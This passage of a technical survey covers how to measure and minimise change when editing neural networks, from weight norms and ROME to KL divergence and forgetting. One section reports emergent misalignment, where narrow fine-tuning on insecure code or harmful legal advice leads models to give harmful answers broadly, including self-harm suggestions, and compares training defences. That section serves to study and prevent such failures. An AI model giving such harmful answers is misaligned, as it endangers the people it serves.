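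Now let $a_1=10$ and $b_1=0.1$ and leave the other two weights at 1. The function is the same for every input, but the derivatives of $f(1,1)$ with respect to $(a_1,b_1,a_2,b_2)$ are $g=(0.1,\,10,\,1,\,1)$, so a small change in $b_1$ has ten times the effect of the same change in $a_2$ or $b_2$. To first order, the nearest edit is $g/\lVert g\rVert^2$, with $\lVert g\rVert^2=102.01$. The second product rises by only $2/102.01\approx0.02$, which gives $f(0,1)\approx1.02$ and $f(1,0)\approx1.98$.

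Two models that computed the same function now give different values of $f(0,1)$ after the same request. Minimizing Euclidean distance therefore violates extensionality, the postulate that equivalent models given equivalent requests end up equivalent. Switching norms doesn't help. With all weights at 1, the smallest $\ell_1$ change affects only one product, and either product gives the same minimum. With the rescaled weights, the smallest change affects only $b_1$ and leaves $f(0,1)$ at 1.

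Every ReLU network has this freedom, because multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same. A deployed model has only one actual set of weights, which fixes the scale of each neuron, but that scale is a by-product of training and gives no reason to protect one answer more than another.

### Patching the function instead

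*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) argues that distance between weights is a poor proxy for distance between functions. Its method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network whose output is zero almost everywhere.

REASSURE relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function on each. Given a faulty input, it finds the region $A$ containing that input, described by inequalities $a_ix\le b_i$ for $i$ in a set $I$. It then solves a linear program for a correction $p(x)=cx+d$ that makes the outputs on $A$ acceptable and whose largest absolute value on $A$ is as small as possible. In one example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 computes $3x_1+x_2-1$ on the faulty region, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). If the output must never exceed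 2, the output at that corner has to fall by at least 1, and the correction $-\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac12x_2$ changes no output in the region by more than 1.

To confine the correction to $A$, Fu and Li build a support network. Writing $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$ for the ReLU, it is

$$s(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i\in I}\big[\sigma(\gamma(b_i-a_ix)+1)-\sigma(\gamma(b_i-a_ix))\big]-|I|+1\Big).$$

Each bracket equals 1 when its inequality holds and falls to 0 once $x$ is past the boundary by $1/\gamma$. The sum reaches $|I|$ only if all the inequalities hold, so $s$ is 1 on $A$ and drops to 0 just outside. The patch is

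$$h(x)=\sigma\big(p(x)+Ks(x)-K\big)-\sigma\big(-p(x)+Ks(x)-K\big),$$

where $K$ is at least as large as any value of $|p|$. On $A$ the patch equals $p(x)$, and wherever $s=0$ it equals 0. Fu and Li prove that for large enough $\gamma$ the patch never makes a correct region incorrect. They also prove that no repaired network that is linear on $A$ has a smaller maximum change in output.

The REASSURE paper compares REASSURE with Goldberger and colleagues' method on the watermarked digit network, using that team's published repaired models. The original network's test accuracy was 96.8 percent.

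| Watermarks removed | Smallest weight change | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 57.1% | 96.8% |
| 25 | 6.7% | 96.8% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 96.8% |

The contrast is real, but watermark removal suits a local patch. Watermarks are arbitrary images that look nothing like digits, so a patch confined to their regions need not affect any digit. The weight-minimal repair, however, altered the output layer, which every digit passes through. The choice of norm also matters, since Goldberger and colleagues kept an average of 86 percent accuracy after removing five watermarks under $\ell_1$.

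A second experiment used another digit classifier, with 98.0 percent accuracy, and repaired it on up to 100 images it had misread. After 100 repairs, its accuracy was 99.0 percent with REASSURE, 96.1 percent with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method and 81.9 percent with fine-tuning. Retraining on the original data also gave 99.0 percent. The misread images came from the 10,000-image test set, so correcting those 100 and nothing else would raise accuracy by one point. REASSURE therefore did no visible harm, but there is no sign that it corrected similar mistakes. Sotoudeh and Thakur's repairs did generalize in their own tests. After they repaired a digit classifier on 100 lines of images, each running from a clear digit to a foggy one, its accuracy on other foggy digits rose from 19.5 to 65.5 percent.

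The third comparison used HCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance network. In 87 regions, the network broke the rule that an aircraft should turn hard right when an intruder approaches from the left. REASSURE repaired all 87 and lowered accuracy only from 97.9 to 97.8 percent. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method also repaired them all, but accuracy fell to 85.6 percent when it changed the first hidden layer and to 70.5 percent when it changed the last. Fu and Li then checked 79 regions where the network correctly followed the mirror-image rule for intruders from the right. The last-layer repair introduced violations in 66 percent of them, and REASSURE introduced none. In an earlier test on a related aircraft network, Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair preserved all 5,466 correct test points, so the harm from a weight-minimal repair varies widely between cases.

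REASSURE adds parameters to the network it repairs. On HCAS, which has about 3,000 parameters, each repaired region added 66 on average, so 87 repairs add roughly 5,700 and nearly triple the network's size. Sotoudeh and Thakur's second copy doubles the network's size regardless of the number of repairs. For large image classifiers, Fu and Li attach the patch to a late layer instead of the input. This added about 500,000 parameters on average, a thousandth of what a patch on the input would need, but the correction is then local only in that layer's values, not in the input. After 50 repairs to a version of the classifier AlexNet, accuracy was 81.3 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for Sotoudeh and Thakur's method and 83.1 percent before the repairs. The guarantees don't extend to language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

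### Rank-one editing

Meng and colleagues also sought a minimal weight change but measured it differently. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a single matrix in a language model. In each layer, a feed-forward block turns its input into a vector $k$, called a key. The block then multiplies $k$ by a matrix $W$ to get a value $v=Wk$, and adds $v$ to the model's running representation of the text. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key.

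They used an experiment called causal tracing to choose where to edit. They added noise to the words naming a subject, such as "Space Needle," which tended to make the model less likely to give the right answer. Then they restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points.

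To make an edit, ROME computes a key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging over 50 short random texts placed before the subject's name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new answer. The search penalizes changes in the model's output for the prompt "[subject] is a", to preserve the model's general information about what the subject is. Finally, ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and changes the other memories as little as possible.

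Let the columns of $K$ be a large sample of keys and the columns of $V$ their values, and assume that the original $W$ is the least-squares fit, so that $WKK^\top=VK^\top$. The problem is to

$$\text{minimize } \lVert\hat WK-V\rVert_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat Wk_*=v_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers and set to zero the derivative of

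$$\tfrac12\lVert\hat WK-V\rVert_F^2-\Lambda^\top(\hat Wk_*-v_*).$$

This gives $\hat WKK^\top=VK^\top+\Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C=KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k_*^\top$, so

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Substituting $\hat W$ into the constraint gives $\Lambda$. The change is rank one, meaning that it is a column vector times a row vector.

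The same algebra shows which distance ROME minimizes. Write $\Delta=\hat W-W$. Because $W$ is the least-squares fit, the cross term vanishes when the objective is expanded, and

$$\lVert\hat WK-V\rVert_F^2=\lVert WK-V\rVert_F^2+\lVert\Delta K\rVert_F^2,\qquad \lVert\Delta K\rVert_F^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top).$$

Only the last term depends on the edit. It is a squared parameter distance in which $C$, the uncentered covariance of the layer's inputs, weights each direction. It also equals the sum of squared changes in the layer's output over the sampled keys. If $C$ were the identity matrix, ROME would minimize ordinary Euclidean distance. With the real $C$, changes add little to this distance in directions where the sampled keys seldom point.

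This removes part of the dependence on parametrization. In the example with $f$, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the weights to edit and $(b_1x_1,\,b_2x_2)$ the key. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated in the sample and equally large on average, the ROME formula gives $f(0,1)=1.5$ for both sets of weights, because rescaling $b_1$ rescales $C$ to match. But this value now depends on the sample. If the average of $x_2^2$ is nine times that of $x_1^2$, then $f(0,1)=1.1$ for both. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text, so their edits protect one layer's output on the keys Wikipedia tends to produce, but don't directly protect the model's final probabilities.

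On CounterFact, ROME gave GPT-2 XL the new answer on 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts and kept the old answer on 75.4 percent of prompts about similar subjects, better than constrained fine-tuning on both. Fifteen volunteers also found its text more consistent with the new fact, though somewhat less fluent. ROME edits one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues designed it to study how models store facts, not for large-scale use. Its edits work in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" leaves the model's answer about Seattle's landmarks unchanged.

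### Editing methods in 2025 and 2026

ROME's direct descendants edit many facts at once and replace the strict constraint with a trade-off. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the common objective as

$$\lambda_1\lVert(W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\rVert_F^2+\lambda_2\lVert(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\rVert_F^2,$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the requested facts and $K_0$ and $V_0$ the memories to preserve. As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the requests become exact, as in ROME. As $\lambda_2$ does, the edit may use only directions that no preserved key uses at all, which is the principle of AlphaEdit, a widely used method from 2025. MEMIT, ROME's successor for thousands of facts, lies in between. No term measures the plain size of $\Delta$. The preserved keys still come from running the model on ordinary text, as *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) describes, so the choice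 of text matters as it did for ROME.

AlphaEdit's guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. *BetaEdit* (2026) measures how much edits disturb the preserved memories of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. AlphaEdit should cause no disturbance, but the disturbance grows with the number of edits and often exceeds MEMIT's, because AlphaEdit only approximates the set of unused directions. Liu and colleagues found that both methods broke down after about 2,000 sequential edits, while 10,000 edits computed jointly still worked. They derived a one-at-a-time update that matches the joint solution except for rounding errors, and so keeps the weights from drifting as edits accumulate.

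Other work changes the target instead of the distance. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) makes the requested change in the layer's output sparse, so that different edits overlap less. *AnyEdit++* (2026) addresses long texts, where a single vector $v_*$ often cannot hold a complex narrative and the edited model's output breaks down.

Fine-tuning has also returned without a limit on distance from the original parameters. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) traced its poor reputation to the way earlier papers ran it. Those papers trained on each fact until the model had learned it and then moved on, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues returned to the usual practice of passing through all the facts repeatedly. For one fine-tuning method on Llama 3, with 1,000 facts, this alone raised the success rate from 75.3 to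 99.7 percent. Updating on small batches instead of single facts then reduced the damage to general abilities. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, handled 100,000 edits and worked on a model with 72 billion parameters. Its success rate was on average 33.72 percent higher than that of the best competing methods.

The norm-constrained version had a success rate near zero in these tests under either procedure. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the implementation, which trained only on the last token of each answer, so the result isn't evidence against limiting the distance. LocFT-BF restricts where the weights may change, usually to a single matrix in one layer, because tuning the whole model harmed general abilities. Almost any layer could learn the new facts, which weakens the case for choosing the layer by causal tracing. Fine-tuning also does well when the new knowledge is a passage of free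 text. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), a fine-tuning method stayed accurate for batches of 1 to 100 edits, and its lead over other methods widened as the batches grew.

### Where parameter distance is still useful

Plain parameter distance can be computed exactly, without choosing inputs or running the model. Output divergence and ROME's weighted norm depend on a sample of text, so both are zero for a change that affects only text outside the sample. To use plain parameter distance, the editor still has to choose a norm and accept the network's existing scaling.

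Small differences are also easy to store and undo. ROME can alter all 10 million entries of one matrix in GPT-2 XL, but the change is rank-one, the product of two vectors with 8,000 numbers in total, and subtracting it restores the original. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one pattern can also reveal which layer was edited. This helps auditors, but easy reversal is a weakness for removal requests because anyone who obtains the difference can put the removed information back.

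Finally, some formal guarantees are statements about weights. Goldberger and colleagues call a set of watermarks $\delta$-resilient if no change of size $\delta$ or less can alter any of their labels, which certifies that something will survive. A guarantee of deletion needs a different distance, from the edited model to the retrained reference model. Suppose someone can prove that the weights $\theta'$ of the edited model lie within $\varepsilon$ of the weights $\theta_{-f}$ of the reference model in straight-line distance. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every weight of both models gives two distributions over parameters whose KL divergence is

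$$\frac{\lVert\theta'-\theta_{-f}\rVert_2^2}{2s^2}\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2s^2}.$$

With enough noise, even someone who can read all the weights will struggle to tell whether the developer edited the model or retrained it. The hard part is proving the bound $\varepsilon$. This is feasible for simple models whose training has a single best solution, such as regularized logistic regression. Training a large language model has no such solution, and keeping the weights close to the original doesn't prove the bound.

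## Keeping the output distribution close to the original

Two models that give the same probabilities have zero output divergence even if their weights differ, so this measure doesn't depend on how a network scales its weights. For a single prompt, it also gives an exact rule for the smallest change that meets a request. Experiments since 2025 have produced conflicting results on whether a small divergence protects a model's other abilities.

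### Lost answers and invented answers

Let $p$ be the original model's distribution over answers to a prompt, and $q$ the edited model's. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$, is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over answers sampled from the original model, while reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$, is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over answers sampled from the edited model.

Suppose the original model gives two good answers a probability of about 0.5 each and a nonsense answer a probability of one in a million. One edited model always gives the first good answer. Its reverse KL is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, but its forward KL is infinite because it never gives the second, which the original gave about half the time. Another edited model gives each good answer probability 0.25 and the nonsense answer 0.5. Its forward KL is 0.69 and its reverse KL is about 6.2. Forward KL is therefore the better choice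 when the main concern is losing abilities, and reverse KL when the main concern is new behavior.

### From probabilities back to weights

For small edits the two directions agree, and both become a weighted distance between parameters. Write $\delta=\theta'-\theta$, and let $g=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the gradient, which gives the effect of each weight on the log-probability of $y$. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

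$$\log p_{\theta+\delta}\approx\log p_\theta+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top(\nabla^2_\theta\log p_\theta)\,\delta.$$

Forward KL is the average of $\log p_\theta-\log p_{\theta+\delta}$ under the original model, so it equals minus the average of the last two terms. The average of $g$ is zero because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\sum_y p_\theta\, g=\sum_y\nabla_\theta p_\theta=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

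The second derivative is $\nabla^2\log p=\nabla^2p/p-gg^\top$, and its first part averages to zero for the same reason. Averaging over inputs as well leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\delta,\qquad F=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[gg^\top\big].$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ weights each direction in parameter space by its effect on the model's final probabilities, much as ROME's matrix $C$ weights directions by their effect on the output of one layer.

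In the simplest case, a model chooses between "true" and "false" and has one parameter, the logit of "true." Then $F=p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 when the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9. Lowering that probability to 0.89 moves the logit by 0.106, and the formula gives 0.00051, close to the exact 0.00052. For a drop to 0.6, the formula gives 0.14, well short of the exact 0.23, so it is reliable only for small edits.

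Because $F$ comes from the outputs, it adjusts when someone rescales the weights. In the example with the function $f$, let $f$ be the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and count the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally. Minimizing KL then gives $f(0,1)=1.5$ for both sets of weights, as ROME's formula did. The edit therefore satisfies extensionality as long as the set of inputs stays the same.

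For a model with 8 billion parameters, $F$ has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, too many to compute. Elastic Weight Consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, keeps only the diagonal, so it penalizes each weight separately by $\tfrac12F_{kk}\delta_k^2$ and ignores interactions between weights.

### The closest distribution that meets a request

Suppose a request demands that the answer to one prompt lie in a set $S$. Any $q$ that meets it is zero outside $S$, and for such a $q$

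$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S).$$

Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero exactly when $q=p(\cdot\mid S)$. For any $S$, conditioning on $S$ is therefore the smallest change that makes $S$ certain, as it was for the book and the magazine. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove this in *RL's Razor* (2025). The resulting divergence is $-\log p(S)$. If the original model gave $S$ a probability of 0.1, the divergence is 2.3 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and if it gave $S$ a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

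A request can also set probabilities short of certainty. Divide the possible answers into groups $E_1,\dots,E_n$ and let the request give each group a new probability $\alpha_i$. The divergence then splits into two sums:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)=\sum_i\alpha_i\log\frac{\alpha_i}{p(E_i)}+\sum_i\alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid E_i)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid E_i)\big).$$

The request fixes the first sum. The second is zero only if the proportions within each group stay as they were, so the closest distribution is

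$$q(y)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,p(y\mid E_i).$$

This is Jeffrey's rule, which Richard Jeffrey proposed for evidence that changes probabilities without making anything certain. Diaconis and Zabell analyzed it as a minimal change in *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) derives the split for two groups and shows that forward KL splits in the same way. Jeffrey's rule therefore gives the minimal change in either direction of KL.

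For example, suppose a model is asked who Mexico's president is and gives López Obrador a probability of 0.70, his predecessor Enrique Peña Nieto 0.15, Sheinbaum 0.10 and everyone else 0.05. If the request sets Sheinbaum to 0.97, the rule divides the remaining 0.03 among the others in their old proportions, so López Obrador gets 0.023, Peña Nieto 0.005 and everyone else 0.002. KLOD's extra training terms serve a similar purpose. But the rule covers only the answers to one prompt, so it doesn't extend the change to the request's consequences.

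### A ratio without a total

Some requests fix the odds within a group of answers but not the group's total probability. Bas van Fraassen described such a case in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981). Private Judy Benjamin is lost on an exercise. Her map shows friendly Blue territory and enemy Red territory, each divided into a headquarters area and a second area, and she gives each of the four areas probability 1/4. Her base radios that it doesn't know which territory she is in, but if she is in Red, the probability that she is in the headquarters area is 3/4. To many people, this message seems to leave the probability that she is in Blue at 1/2.

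Minimizing reverse KL gives a different result. Let $r$ be the new probability of Red. The proportions within Blue don't change, so the divergence is

$$r\ln\frac{r}{0.5}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{0.5}+rd,\qquad d=\tfrac34\ln\tfrac{3/4}{1/2}+\tfrac14\ln\tfrac{1/4}{1/2}\approx0.131.$$

The extra term $d$ applies only to probability in Red, so moving some probability from Red to Blue lowers the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=-d$ and $r=1/(1+e^d)\approx0.467$. The probability of Blue rises from 0.50 to about 0.533.

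Judy's probability of being in Blue would have risen by the same amount if the figure in the message had been 1/4 instead of 3/4, and any figure except 1/2 would have raised it. She could therefore predict, before the message arrived, that almost any message of this form would make her more confident of being in Blue, so it's hard to see why she should wait for the message before becoming more confident.

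Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern (1997) argue that Judy should condition on receiving the message, which requires a larger model that includes what her base might have sent. This can give the intuitive answer without minimization. Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2011) apply Jeffrey's rule to three groups, Blue and the two Red areas, with Blue fixed at 0.50. Stefan Lukits (2014) defends the answer of 0.533, arguing that its critics rely on independence assumptions that the story doesn't support.

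The direction of the divergence matters here, although it didn't for Jeffrey's rule. In forward KL, the penalty for changing the odds within Red has a fixed weight of 0.5 that doesn't depend on $r$, so minimizing the divergence leaves Blue at 0.50. An editor who penalizes reverse KL and asks only for 3-to-1 odds between two equally probable answers will likewise lower their combined probability. Including the combined probability in the request prevents this.

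### Does divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why some training methods damage a model's older abilities more than others when it learns a new task. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and training raises the probability of the successful ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used the same prompts for both methods, added no KL penalty and trained dozens of models with different settings. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six standard benchmarks. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced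 them substantially.

To find out what predicts this damage, they built a small test called ParityMNIST, in which a network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on this task and on recognizing pictures of clothing, then continued training on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy on clothing fell. For each candidate measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve to the results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

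| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Straight-line distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weights, $\ell_1$ | 0.34 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, $\ell_1$ | 0.52 |
| Activations, $\ell_2$ | 0.55 |

Straight-line distance between output distributions did no better than two of the three weight measures, so measuring outputs isn't enough by itself. The Fisher-weighted distance approximates KL for small changes, but it did much worse than KL, possibly because fine-tuning moved the networks too far for the approximation to hold. In the language models, forward KL reached an $R^2$ of 0.71.

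To test whether KL divergence causes forgetting or merely correlates with it, Shenfeld and colleagues computed "oracle" labels, which keep the network as close as possible to its original distribution while making every answer correct. Suppose the original network assigns probability 0.18 to each even digit and 0.02 to each odd digit when shown a 4. Conditioning on "even" raises each even digit to 0.20, and the KL divergence from the original is $-\ln0.9\approx0.11$ nats. Training the network to answer "0" for every even digit gives a divergence of $-\ln0.18\approx1.71$ nats. Supervised fine-tuning on the oracle labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Another network, trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning model, matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The target distribution therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

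Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original distribution because it reweights answers the model already gives. In an idealized setting, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it converges to the successful distribution closest to the starting point in reverse KL. The proof relies on an assumption about which distributions the model can represent that neural networks don't generally satisfy, so for real models the result explains the tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

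### Challenges to the forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on inputs from the new task, while forgetting happens on other inputs. The Fisher formula shows how a model can forget even when KL on the new task is small. Suppose a model has two weights, and new-task answers depend only on the first and old-task answers only on the second. Changing the second weight then produces zero KL on the new task, however much it damages performance on the old one.

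Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a guarantee that uses inputs from the old task. If answers have at most $H$ tokens, scores vary by at most $B$, and $\bar D$ is the average forward KL per token on text the old model produces, then

$$|\text{old score}-\text{new score}|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac H2\,\bar D}.$$

If scores range from 0 to 1, answers have at most 100 tokens and $\bar D=0.001$, average performance can fall by at most 22 percentage points. This bound is loose, but KL measured on the new task alone gives no comparable bound.

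They then trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence. With the 4-billion-parameter model, standard reinforcement learning reached an average final accuracy of 48.5 percent, and adding a KL penalty on the current task raised this to 52.2 percent. Across three model sizes, however, such penalties gave no consistent gain and reduced learning. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports only a modest effect from the standard KL penalty.

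Luo and colleagues' own method reached 67.3 percent without storing any old data. It treats the weights that changed most during earlier tasks as the ones with large Fisher values, and penalizes further changes to them under the $\ell_1$ norm. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2 percent. Parameter distance can therefore work well when it is measured only over the weights that matter for the old behavior.

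In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested the forgetting law on a problem closer to knowledge editing. They trained language models on new documents and compared the KL divergence on those documents with losses in mathematics and instruction-following performance. For synthetic news articles, the correlations were positive, between 0.22 and 0.54. For BioASQ, a biomedical collection, three of the four were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55, and the fourth was 0.39. Each correlation is based on only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. None does, so these results neither confirm nor refute the law.

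The same experiments show that a KL penalty can be unreliable. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the news articles, its mathematics score fell from 37.2 to 23.9. With the penalty it fell only to 36.2, but the penalty also lowered the score on the news from 44.6 to 37.4. The penalty barely helped the 7-billion-parameter version, whose mathematics score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without it and to 27.6 with it.

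Making KL the main training objective gave better results. Here, a frozen copy of the model receives the first part of a document and predicts the next sentence. The trained copy receives only that sentence and learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities. It thus learns to respond without the document as the original model does with it. On the news articles, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.2, compared with 40.9 for ordinary fine-tuning, and its mathematics score fell only to 44.3. Slower fine-tuning protected mathematics equally well, but the model learned less, scoring 36.3 on the news.

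*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct counterexample. A model with additional reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than a supervised model, even though its KL from the original was larger. It also kept more of the attention heads that the original had used for the trained task, 68 percent compared with 52 percent. The comparison covers one 3-billion-parameter model. The result is compatible with Luo and colleagues' bound, which limits the damage a given divergence can do but doesn't imply that a larger divergence always does more damage.

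*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that the learning rate mattered more for forgetting than whether a model trained on its own outputs. A low learning rate may also keep KL small, so this finding is stronger evidence against the advantage of reinforcement learning than against KL as a predictor of forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports KL as a predictor. After fine-tuning on mathematics, models that had moved further in KL lost more safety and helpfulness, though larger models lost less.

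Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan distinguish two kinds of forgetting, in which a model either stops producing an old behavior or produces it in a distorted form. They represent the model as a mixture that gives its old behavior weight $\beta$ and its new behavior weight $1-\beta$. Supervised training on new data alone minimizes the KL divergence from the new data to the model. If the two behaviors don't overlap and the model already represents the new one correctly, this divergence is $\log\frac1{1-\beta}$, which is smallest at $\beta=0$, so the old behavior disappears even if the model represented it perfectly. Mixing in a fraction $\lambda$ of old examples moves the minimum to $\beta=\lambda$.

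They contrast this with a form of reinforcement learning that minimizes reverse KL toward a target in which the old behavior has share $\alpha$. That objective is minimized at $\beta=\alpha$. It distorts the old behavior, but the distortion shrinks exponentially as the two behaviors grow more distinct. When the model represents both behaviors correctly, however, forward KL toward the same target is also minimized at $\beta=\alpha$, so much of the contrast comes from including the old behavior in the target. The theory also has no prompts, so raising the probability of the new behavior lowers that of the old, whereas a language model has a separate distribution for every prompt.

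A deeper objection is that some changes in output are justified. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee et al., 2025) defines forgetting as a loss of consistency in a learner's predictions about the future, and proves that exact Bayesian updating causes none. Conditioning on a surprising fact can move a distribution by many nats without any forgetting in this sense, but a KL penalty still penalizes the change.

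### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in response to an everyday question. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is an extreme failure of the scope criterion because training on one narrow behavior changes many others.

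Minimizing parameter distance (the norm of the weight change) may even favor general misalignment over the narrow behavior alone. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, models can learn only the narrow behavior, but the general one is a more stable and efficient solution. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues explain in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026) that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights.

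Kaczér and colleagues tested whether penalties during training prevent narrow fine-tuning from causing harmful answers to general questions. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful legal advice, and on similar sets for medicine, security and code. Another language model then judged its answers to general questions and to held-out questions from the training subject. An ideal method would keep harmful answers to general questions near zero while letting the model learn the narrow behavior. The results for legal advice were as follows.

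| Training method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 25.29% | 22.73% |
| With a KL penalty | 2.21% | 8.73% |
| With a feature-distance penalty | 26.75% | 22.03% |
| With selected harmless examples | 0.79% | 21.73% |

The KL penalty removed about nine tenths of the general misalignment, but also more than half of the narrow learning. The feature-distance penalty, which limits how far the model's internal activations move, had almost no effect on either. The best method added 5 percent harmless training examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than an aligned model did. Each figure comes from a single run, but the KL penalty showed the same pattern in all four subjects.

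The penalty suppressed the narrow behavior because Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the harmful training examples, where the model was supposed to change. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* instead applied KL regularization to other domains and produced models that gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

Kaczér and colleagues also tested harmless tasks. In one, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. On the first tier of altered tasks, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0 to 30.00 percent, but with the KL penalty it stayed at 0.00. The penalty also blocked learning on the two harder tiers, but did no harm when the symbols kept their usual meanings. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy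 rose from 0 to 44.55 percent with the penalty and to 41.60 percent without it.

Both tasks were new to the model, but the altered symbols contradicted something it had learned thoroughly. That may explain the difference, although Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often a KL penalty would hinder real tasks. An edit that replaces a well-learned fact also contradicts earlier learning, so it is closer to the altered symbols than to Faroese.

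Measurements of emergent misalignment also depend on details of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but that differences in response length largely explained this. When the lengths were equalized, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

### What an average hides

Output divergence is an average over prompts, so a severe change on a rare prompt barely affects it. If an edit causes a divergence of 5 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and none on the others, the average is only 0.0005 nats. If the original model was almost certain of its answer to that prompt, a forward KL of 5 means that the edited model gives that answer a probability of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 percent. Lowering the probability of "true" from 0.90 to 0.89 on every prompt would produce nearly the same average, although the most likely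 answer would stay the same on every prompt.

A penalty on the average divergence does little to protect the answer to the rare prompt. At the weight of 0.1 that Kaczér and colleagues used, losing that answer would add 0.00005 to the training loss, which even a slight improvement on the requested change would outweigh. Testing may not reveal that the answer is gone either, because a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of containing no prompt of the affected kind, and the measured divergence would then be zero. Reporting the largest divergence along with the average helps only if the sample includes the affected prompt, so an editor who needs to preserve a particular answer has to name it in the request and test it separately.

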